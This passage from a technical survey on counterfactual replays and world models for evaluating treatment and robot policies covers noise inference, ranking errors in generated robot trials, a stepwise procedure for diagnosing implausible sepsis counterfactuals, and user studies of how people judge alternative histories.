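Recorded noise does better in the first two rows almost by definition, because new noise isn't supposed to recreate the same obstacles. The difference in collisions is also uncertain, because the standard deviation across training runs with new noise was 14.1 percentage points, so a few very bad runs may account for much of the gap. A policy trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, using neither kind of generated frame, hit 3.27 per cent of obstacles.

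Kim and colleagues also checked whether the inferred noise revealed which action the agent had taken. Perfectly inferred noise would not, but a small classifier identified the recorded action from the noise with 98 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Such contamination could carry an action-dependent error into a replay, but it had no detectable effect on the new frames. A classifier that saw the new frame, the previous frame and the new action identified the recorded action 53.4 per cent of the time, compared with 54.8 per cent for one that did not see the new frame.

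Shared noise didn't always help. In a game with two actions where chance largely decided which was better, it made the policy updates 3.45 times as variable as independent noise did. When Kim and colleagues added enough randomness that affected both actions equally, shared noise cut the variability to about a third. All these experiments are about learning a policy, and none measures how accurately replays estimate a fixed policy's average reward, which is what an analyst testing a policy wants to know.

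### A proposal for robots that handle objects

Yang and colleagues design a counterfactual model for robot arms. It infers hidden properties such as mass and friction, along with the chance disturbance at that moment, from the history of the scene, the robot's action and the recorded result. For example, if the robot pushed a red block into a blue one, the model can predict what would have happened if the robot had grasped the red block instead. It keeps the inferred mass and friction but recalculates which objects touch, so it may no longer predict a collision. An object that neither action affects keeps its recorded position.

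The model adds the predicted difference between the actions to the recorded result. That prediction is meant to be specific to the scene, because an average across scenes can be badly wrong. If a push moves the blue block 10 centimetres in half of all scenes and not at all in the others, the average is 5 centimetres, which is off by 5 centimetres in every scene. Yang and colleagues prove that the mean squared error from using the average equals the variance of the effect across scenes, which is 25 square centimetres here. They acknowledge that ordinary records can't determine the effect in an individual scene, so it has to come from the model's structure.

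The model's training includes a round-trip test meant to reduce confusion between the effect of an action and luck. The model predicts the result of another action, infers the situation again from that prediction, and then has to recover the original result under the original action.

*WhatIf* describes planned experiments but reports no results. Researchers would obtain the true counterfactual by copying a simulated scene and running a different action with the same random seed. The tasks include pushing, grasping and placing objects. Some use CausalWorld, a simulator in which researchers can change properties such as mass. The baselines include replays in the style of Buesing and colleagues, independent rollouts for each action, and Counterfactual Quotient Models, which isolate the part of the future that depends on the action.

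Yang and colleagues plan to measure how many rollouts each method needs to rank actions correctly. In theory, if two plans' results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9 in shared situations, pairing needs a tenth as many rollouts as independent draws. Pairing saves computation but doesn't remove model error that depends on the action.

### Robot world models as policy evaluators

Robotics researchers can check their estimates against real trials, which hospital researchers usually can't do. Many robotics researchers now test policies in *world models*, neural networks that generate video of what would happen after each action. They usually use fresh rollouts. For example, *GigaWorld-1* (2026) starts from an initial observation, lets each policy act inside the generated world, and evaluates the world model by how well the policies' scores agree with their scores in real trials.

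Results from world models often agree well with those from real trials. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that their generated trials preserved the relative rankings of policies, although the model showed the robot's arm better than its contact with objects. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) evaluated six policies in 90 matched sessions each and reported a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates. The world model in that study received only the first observation and the sequence of actions. If those actions came from the real trial, they would reveal something about how it went, because a robot that misses an object usually reaches for it again.

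A high correlation doesn't mean the predicted success rates are correct. If a model added 20 percentage points to every policy's success rate, the correlation would still be perfect. As with residuals, an error that is the same for every policy cancels out in a ranking. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both models it tested made tasks easier than they are in reality, though one ranked the policies more accurately.

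Errors that depend on what the robot does don't cancel. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a baseline model that showed robots completing tasks after they had failed to grasp the object. According to the line fitted to its results, a policy that never succeeded would get a predicted success rate of about 9 per cent, while one that always succeeded would get about 100 per cent, so weak policies benefited most. Further training reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator. *PlayWorld* (2026) also found that imagined successes could cause large errors for individual policies, even though its model's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with real success rates.

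Such errors can reverse a ranking. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), the policy Octo scored higher than OpenVLA in some models that generated each frame in only two steps, the opposite of the real result. A good result for one set of policies may not hold for another. *RoboScape* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.953 with a simulator, but its policies were versions of one policy saved during training. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a model tuned on familiar versions may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model.

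None of these robot studies compares replays with fresh rollouts. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) calls its rollouts counterfactual but doesn't infer the noise from a recorded outcome. *Twin Rollouts* (2026) uses the same noise for two actions, but its model generates both versions of events. Since neither comes from a real episode, the shared noise can't correct an unrealistic noise distribution.

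Robotics researchers already have data for a direct comparison. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* ran six policies on the same 90 sessions. If the model allowed it, an analyst could infer the noise in one policy's real trials and replay those trials with another policy's actions. Comparing the results with the second policy's real success rate would show whether replays or fresh rollouts gave the better estimate.

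## Finding the cause of an implausible counterfactual

When a doctor rejects a replay, the developers learn that something is wrong but not what. The fault may lie in the transition model, the program that inferred the noise, the choice of SCM, the analyst's question, or the doctor's own judgement. Each needs a different repair. For example, adding glucose to the model won't help if the program used another patient's noise.

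### Conflicts with the record and with medicine

Some replays contradict the episode they came from. A replay must match the record until the actions first differ. If it later reaches the recorded state and action at the same step, it must also move to the recorded next state. If a replay breaks either rule, the code has an error, which people can spot without medical training.

Other replays match the record wherever they have to but contradict what doctors know, such as the one in which the patient went home despite dangerously low glucose. The program worked correctly there, but the model it used was wrong. Finding such a conflict usually takes someone who knows the disease, and that person can be mistaken.

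A program can find a few simple conflicts with medical knowledge. The AI Clinician's states group patients by 47 variables, including age, so a replay could move a 40-year-old into a cluster of patients mostly in their seventies. An analyst can list the facts that no treatment changes and search every replay for steps that contradict them.

### Checking the replay program

Programming errors can make a replayed episode differ from the record. A program might apply the noise from step 4 at step 5, or add a minimum probability to the model when it infers the noise but not when it replays the episode.

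Researchers who generate counterfactual images use a similar check. Their models change one cause of a picture, such as the thickness of a drawn line, and keep everything else the same. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, write such a model as a function f(x, c, c′), where x is the original image, c its actual causes and c′ the changed ones. They test three properties:

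- Composition: if nothing changes, the image stays the same, so f(x, c, c) = x.
- Effectiveness: the new image really has the causes c′.
- Reversibility: changing the causes and then changing them back restores the original, so f(f(x, c, c′), c′, c) = x.

Composition and effectiveness are axioms that hold in every causal model, so a clear violation of either shows that the program is not computing counterfactuals correctly. Monteiro and colleagues measure the size of each violation, for example as the difference between the original image and the output. They also apply the unchanged causes several times in a row, which makes small corruptions add up until they are visible.

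For a treatment policy, the composition test replays the recorded actions and checks that the result matches the record. A program that ignored the policy and always returned the record would pass, so the analyst also has to check effectiveness. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a useless image model that never changes the picture gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility. Checking effectiveness with images takes a second model to recognise the causes in the new picture, and that model may also be wrong. With a replay, the analyst can print the actions and compare them with the policy's choices.

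Reversibility applies only when a single noise value could have produced the observation. In the blood-pressure example, changing the dose took the patient from 62 to 70, and changing it back gives 62 again. A correct Gumbel-max program can fail the reversibility test. In the four-outcome example, a replay can move from outcome 2 to outcome 4. If the program then treats outcome 4 as the record, infers new noise and restores the original action, it returns to outcome 2 only 12 per cent of the time. Monteiro and colleagues note that in most real applications it is hard to know whether the true process is reversible.

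*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter composition test, which compares making several changes one after another with making them all at once. Raising a patient's fluid dose and then the vasopressor dose should give the same result as raising both together. Even the basic composition test can't be applied to some models. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), for example, reports no composition score because the measure is ill-defined for its image-generation method.

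A program can pass every test and still give the wrong answer. If the noise works in the opposite direction under the larger dose, the patient's pressure goes from 62 to 86 and then back to 62, but this version satisfies all three properties as well as the one that gives 70. The tests also don't compare the model's predicted averages with data, so the averages could be wrong under both doses.

### Seven causes of the same mistake

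Suppose the program passes its tests, and a replay shows a patient going home much earlier than a doctor thinks possible. Any of the remaining causes could produce this result. If the analyst had skipped the tests, a programming error could also have produced it.

| Cause | How it could send the patient home too early |
|---|---|
| Faulty noise inference | The program uses noise from another patient's record |
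| Choice of SCM | The model allows discharge or a longer stay, and the chosen SCM makes discharge much more likely for this patient |
| Wrong or thinly supported probability | Only three patients received the treatment, and all three went home |
| Missing variable | The model has no information about glucose |
| Miscoded outcome | The data count a transfer to another ward as a discharge home |
| Badly posed query | The analyst asked for treatment to stop at step 2 instead of step 12 |
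| Mistaken reviewer | Patients like this one do go home that quickly |

The following procedure separates them. It starts with the cheapest checks and leaves the ones that require a new model until later.

1. Write down the objection and check the query. The doctor names the event, the step and the fact that makes the event implausible. The analyst confirms that the replay used the intended actions. A vague objection can't be tested later, and a replay of the wrong actions is not evidence about the policy.
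2. Replay the recorded actions. If the result differs from the record in even one draw of the noise, the analyst has to repair the program before reading any other replay.
3. Change the SCM, or calculate bounds without added assumptions. If the implausible event is common under one SCM and rare under another, the objection may concern the SCM alone. If it is common under all of them, the cause lies elsewhere.
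4. Count the recorded cases behind the decisive transition, which is the step where the replay does what the doctor considers impossible. Then read some of the original charts. A low count points to a poorly supported probability, and the charts can reveal a miscoded outcome. They can also show that the event really happened to similar patients, in which case the doctor may be wrong.
5. Refit the model and the policy on resampled episodes. The count covers one transition, but the policy's choice depends on estimates for every state that might follow. If the policy stops treatment in only half of the refitted versions, its recommendation depends heavily on chance. Resampling can't supply outcomes that the records lack, so it doesn't replace the count.
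6. Add the suspected variable and refit. If its absence caused the error, the implausible event should become rare for this patient. Any new variable splits the data into smaller groups and changes some predictions by chance, so the analyst should also try a copy of the variable with its values shuffled among patients.
7. Test the suspicion on all episodes, preferably ones that the model was not fitted to. An explanation that suits one chart may not apply to anyone else.

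An implausible replay can have several causes at once, so the analyst should repeat the procedure after each fix. In the simulated sepsis study, the policy performed badly even when the model included glucose and diabetes.

### Following the procedure to a missing variable

Consider an invented hospital where 85 per cent of patients who look stable have normal glucose. If treatment stops, each of these patients leaves within the next step with probability 0.9. The other 15 per cent have low glucose and can't leave. A model that doesn't include glucose gives every stable-looking patient the same chance:

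0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.765.

One patient looked stable, but a blood test just before the decision showed low glucose. Her doctors continued treatment, and she stayed in hospital. The policy under test stops treatment, and in most counterfactual trajectories she goes home. The reviewing doctor objects that nobody with such low glucose could leave at that step. The blood test came before the actions differed, so its result applies to both the recorded and counterfactual trajectories. The analyst confirms that the policy stops treatment at that step, and that replaying the doctors' actions always reproduces her recorded trajectory.

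The next possible cause to check is the SCM. Suppose a patient's treatment continued and she remained stable in hospital. For continued treatment, the learned model predicts a 0.95 chance of that outcome and a 0.05 chance of getting worse. If treatment stops, it predicts a 0.765 chance that she leaves and a 0.235 chance that she remains stable in hospital. Given what happened to her, a Gumbel-max replay puts her chance of leaving if treatment had stopped at 0.76. Across all SCMs that match these probabilities, that chance ranges from (0.95 + 0.765 − 1) / 0.95 ≈ 0.75 to 0.765 / 0.95 ≈ 0.81. Her true chance is zero, so changing the SCM can't remove the error.

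The analyst then counts 2,000 patients in this state whose treatment stopped, of whom 1,530 left. The 95 per cent interval for the probability of leaving is narrow, from about 0.75 to 0.78. The analyst also checks the charts of 50 patients who left and confirms that they went home. When the analyst refits the model and policy on resampled episodes, the probability hardly changes and the policy still stops treatment. Neither a small sample nor miscoding seems to be the cause.

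Adding glucose to the model changes the result. Suppose that doctors in this hospital had stopped treatment without regard to glucose. Of the 2,000 patients, 1,700 had normal glucose, and 1,530 of those left the hospital. None of the 300 with low glucose did. The refitted model gives a probability of leaving of 0.9 for normal glucose and 0 for low glucose, so the patient, whose glucose was low, stays in the hospital in every replay. Splitting the data can't account for this change, because with shuffled glucose values the smaller group's estimate would usually fall between 0.72 and 0.81.

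For the last step, the analyst uses 400 patients whose records played no part in fitting the original model.

| Held-out patients | Number | Predicted to leave without glucose in the model | Actually left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal glucose | 340 | 260 | 306 |
| Low glucose | 60 | 46 | 0 |
| All | 400 | 306 | 306 |

The original model predicts outcomes that are far too good for one group and too bad for the other. These errors cancel, so the total is exactly right and an overall check would not have found the fault. The analyst used the doctor's objection to decide how to divide the patients.

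If nobody had measured glucose, the analyst could still find signs of a missing variable by looking at patients who fail to leave when doctors first stop treatment, and whose doctors try again later. About 64 per cent of these patients (0.15 / 0.235) have low glucose. If their glucose doesn't change, only about 33 per cent of the group (0.36 × 0.9) will leave at the second attempt. The model predicts 76.5 per cent because it treats the two attempts as independent. A difference this large suggests that some lasting trait is missing from the model, but someone with medical knowledge would have to propose what it is.

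### When the records can't show the fault

The glucose test worked because doctors had stopped treatment for some patients with low glucose. Doctors at a more careful hospital would stop it only when glucose was normal. The model would then learn a discharge probability of 0.9, which would be correct for every held-out patient whose treatment stopped. Adding glucose to the model wouldn't reveal the problem, because the records would include no patients whose treatment stopped while their glucose was low. The doctor's objection would still be right, but the analyst couldn't confirm it from these records.

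Cornish and colleagues describe the same problem with cars. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but makes one with old pads skid. Drivers know how old their pads are and avoid braking hard on old ones, but the data don't include pad age, so hard braking appears to work well. A simulator that represents only cars with new pads matches the data, while one that correctly represents the whole fleet appears to be wrong.

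They call a simulator *interventionally correct* if, for each starting condition and sequence of actions, it gives the same distribution of results as the real process. No number of ordinary records can establish this without further assumptions, because records don't show how patients would have responded to treatments they did not receive.

Records can still show that a simulator is wrong if doctors took the simulated action for enough of the group, as in the earlier example of 100 patients. Suppose the model without glucose predicts that 76.5 per cent of stable patients with low glucose would leave if treatment stopped, but none of those whose treatment did stop left. If doctors stopped treatment for more than 23.5 per cent of the group, the prediction must be wrong, even if all the other patients would have left.

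Testing a sequence of treatments is harder because few patients receive exactly that sequence. An older method, which Charles Manski published in 1990, can usually narrow the group only by facts known at the start. Cornish and colleagues also use later measurements. They follow each patient for as long as the real treatments match the sequence, and keep the patient in the group if the measurements up to that point fit. Patients who complete the sequence contribute their actual results, while the others get the lowest possible value for one bound and the highest for the other. As a fraction of the full range of possible values,

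width of the bounds = 1 − the share of the group that completed the sequence.

If 80 per cent completed it, the bounds cover a fifth of the possible range.

Cornish and colleagues tested the Pulse Physiology Engine against data from the first four hours of 11,677 sepsis patients' stays in intensive care. They set aside 5 per cent of the patients to choose which groups, treatments and measurements to examine, and tested 1,442 hypotheses on the rest. After correcting for the number of tests, they found errors in 10 of the 14 physiological quantities. Pulse consistently underestimated chloride and skin temperature and overestimated sodium and glucose. For chloride, the new method rejected 24 of 94 hypotheses, while the older one rejected 1 of 46.

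Comparing the simulator's predictions directly with the records would have been misleading. In one pair of examples, the test rejected the bicarbonate predictions for one group but not the other, even though the rejected predictions were closer to the recorded values. The test result depends on how many patients followed the treatment as well as how they fared, so two similar graphs can lead to different conclusions.

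After a rejection, developers know which patients, treatment and measurement to investigate, but not the cause, which could be a missing variable or a poor estimate. A simulator may pass because it is correct, or because too few patients in the groups where it fails received the relevant treatment. Cornish and colleagues assume that future patients will respond like those in the records, and they call their way of choosing groups ad hoc.

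A test that compares group averages can't help an analyst choose a structural causal model (SCM), because every SCM that fits the transition model gives the same averages. Tests from image research examine how a program changes one observation, but any SCM that the program implements consistently will pass. A counterfactual replay could therefore pass both kinds of test and still be wrong about an individual patient.

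### How well people judge alternative histories

The procedure starts with a doctor's objection, so its reliability depends on how often doctors notice faults and how often they reject correct replays. Suppose 10 of 100 replays are wrong, and a doctor rejects 8 of those 10 but also 18 of the 90 correct ones. Only 8 of the 26 rejections, or 31 per cent, would identify a real fault, so if developers changed the model after every objection, most of the changes would be unnecessary.

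Ji and colleagues showed that reviewers can find real faults by reading charts alongside simulations, but didn't measure how often reviewers are right. The available user studies tested members of the public on simpler tasks, and the results were discouraging.

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, recruited participants online to watch a program navigate a grid of four rooms. The program did well when it started in one room and badly when it started in another. Some participants saw ten ordinary runs from the room where it did well, and others saw runs containing the moments when it was most certain of its choice. The rest saw runs in which a separate policy first moved the program to varied places. These last runs are fresh rollouts from new starting points, although Frost and colleagues call them counterfactual.

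Participants then picked the program's real behaviour in an unfamiliar room from three videos. Those who had seen the varied runs were right 36 per cent of the time, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Those who had seen the moments of certainty were right 15 per cent of the time, and those who had seen the ordinary runs 4 per cent. The varied runs therefore mainly kept people from being misled. Each group had only ten participants. In another task, participants predicted whether the program would succeed from a given position. All three groups were right between 63 and 69 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between them.

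*ACTER* comes closer to a test of replays because it keeps the chance events of the original episode. In its user study, 60 people saw ten car crashes with explanations. Half were told which action to change and what to do instead, while the others were told only which action to change. Everyone then saw nine new crashes without explanations. Both groups identified the right action in about 42 per cent of cases. Those who had been told what to do instead found a way to prevent the crash in 17 per cent of cases, compared with 18.5 per cent for the others.

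People who saw the full alternatives nevertheless reported more confidence in their understanding and rated the explanations as more useful and detailed. A hospital should therefore not take doctors' satisfaction with replays as a sign that they can find errors. But neither study included doctors or asked anyone to find a fault in a learned dynamics model. *ACTER* ran its alternatives in the driving simulator itself, so there were no model errors to find. Specialists with a full chart and plenty of time may do much better.

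A hospital could test how reliably its doctors judge replays by mixing in real histories in the same format. The real histories happened, so a doctor who calls one impossible has either made a mistake or found an error in the data. If doctors reject 20 per cent of real histories and 25 per cent of replays, the rejections are weak evidence against the model. The analyst could also plant known errors, such as a discharge with low glucose, and count how many the doctors find.

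### When the program answers a different question

A replay can make no sense simply because the query was wrong. This is more likely when people ask for alternatives in ordinary language. In a test of *TalkToAgent* with 90 questions about a learned controller for water tanks, the best language model sent 97.5 per cent to the right tool, and the smallest sent between 85 and 89 per cent. Most errors involved requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could handle.

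Choosing the right tool doesn't guarantee the right actions. In one case, a user asked for a pump to be set to its maximum whenever a tank's level fell below 0.2. The policy the language model wrote didn't always do this, and the system's own check caught the error.

Some words have several reasonable meanings. *TalkToAgent* interprets a request for "conservative" behaviour as a request for slower changes:

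new action = previous new action + α × (original action − previous new action),

with α between 0 and 1. That suits a pump, but a doctor who asks for conservative treatment may want less of a drug. Suppose the doctors cut a vasopressor from 0.4 to 0 and kept it there. With α at 0.3, the "conservative" alternative would give 0.28 at the next step and 0.20 at the one after. A reviewer who expected a lower dose would see the patient receiving a drug that the real doctors had stopped. Showing the exact doses next to the question would reveal the misunderstanding before anyone blamed the transition model.

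### Hindsight and extreme cases

Reviewers usually know what happened to the real patient. People who know that a patient died tend to think the death was predictable, so a doctor may dismiss a simulated recovery that was quite possible when the treatment decision was made. Hiding the whole outcome would not solve this, because a counterfactual is supposed to take later events into account, such as a drug reaction.

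Reviewing the case in two stages would reduce the problem. The doctor first reads the chart up to the point where the actions differ, and judges whether the policy's choice was reasonable and how likely each result would be. The doctor then reads the rest of the chart and says which later facts would also have applied under the policy's treatment. A doctor who objects only in the second stage should be able to name the fact that supports the objection. The patient's death is not enough, because it happened under a different treatment.

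The choice of charts can also lead reviewers to overestimate how often replays are faulty. Analysts often select the patients with the largest predicted improvements, because errors are easier to find among them. The model's errors help put patients in that group, so faulty replays are probably more common there than in the full set. If reviewers find faults in 15 of the 20 most extreme cases, the share of faulty replays in the full set is probably below 75 per cent.

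In contrast, many of Frost and colleagues' participants saw only runs from the room where the program did well, and then misjudged how it would behave elsewhere. A useful review therefore includes a random sample of episodes as well as the extreme ones. The sample has to be fairly large to be reassuring. Even if reviewers can recognise every fault, finding none in 20 random replays shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that no more than about 14 per cent of all replays are faulty. With 60 replays, the limit falls to about 5 per cent.
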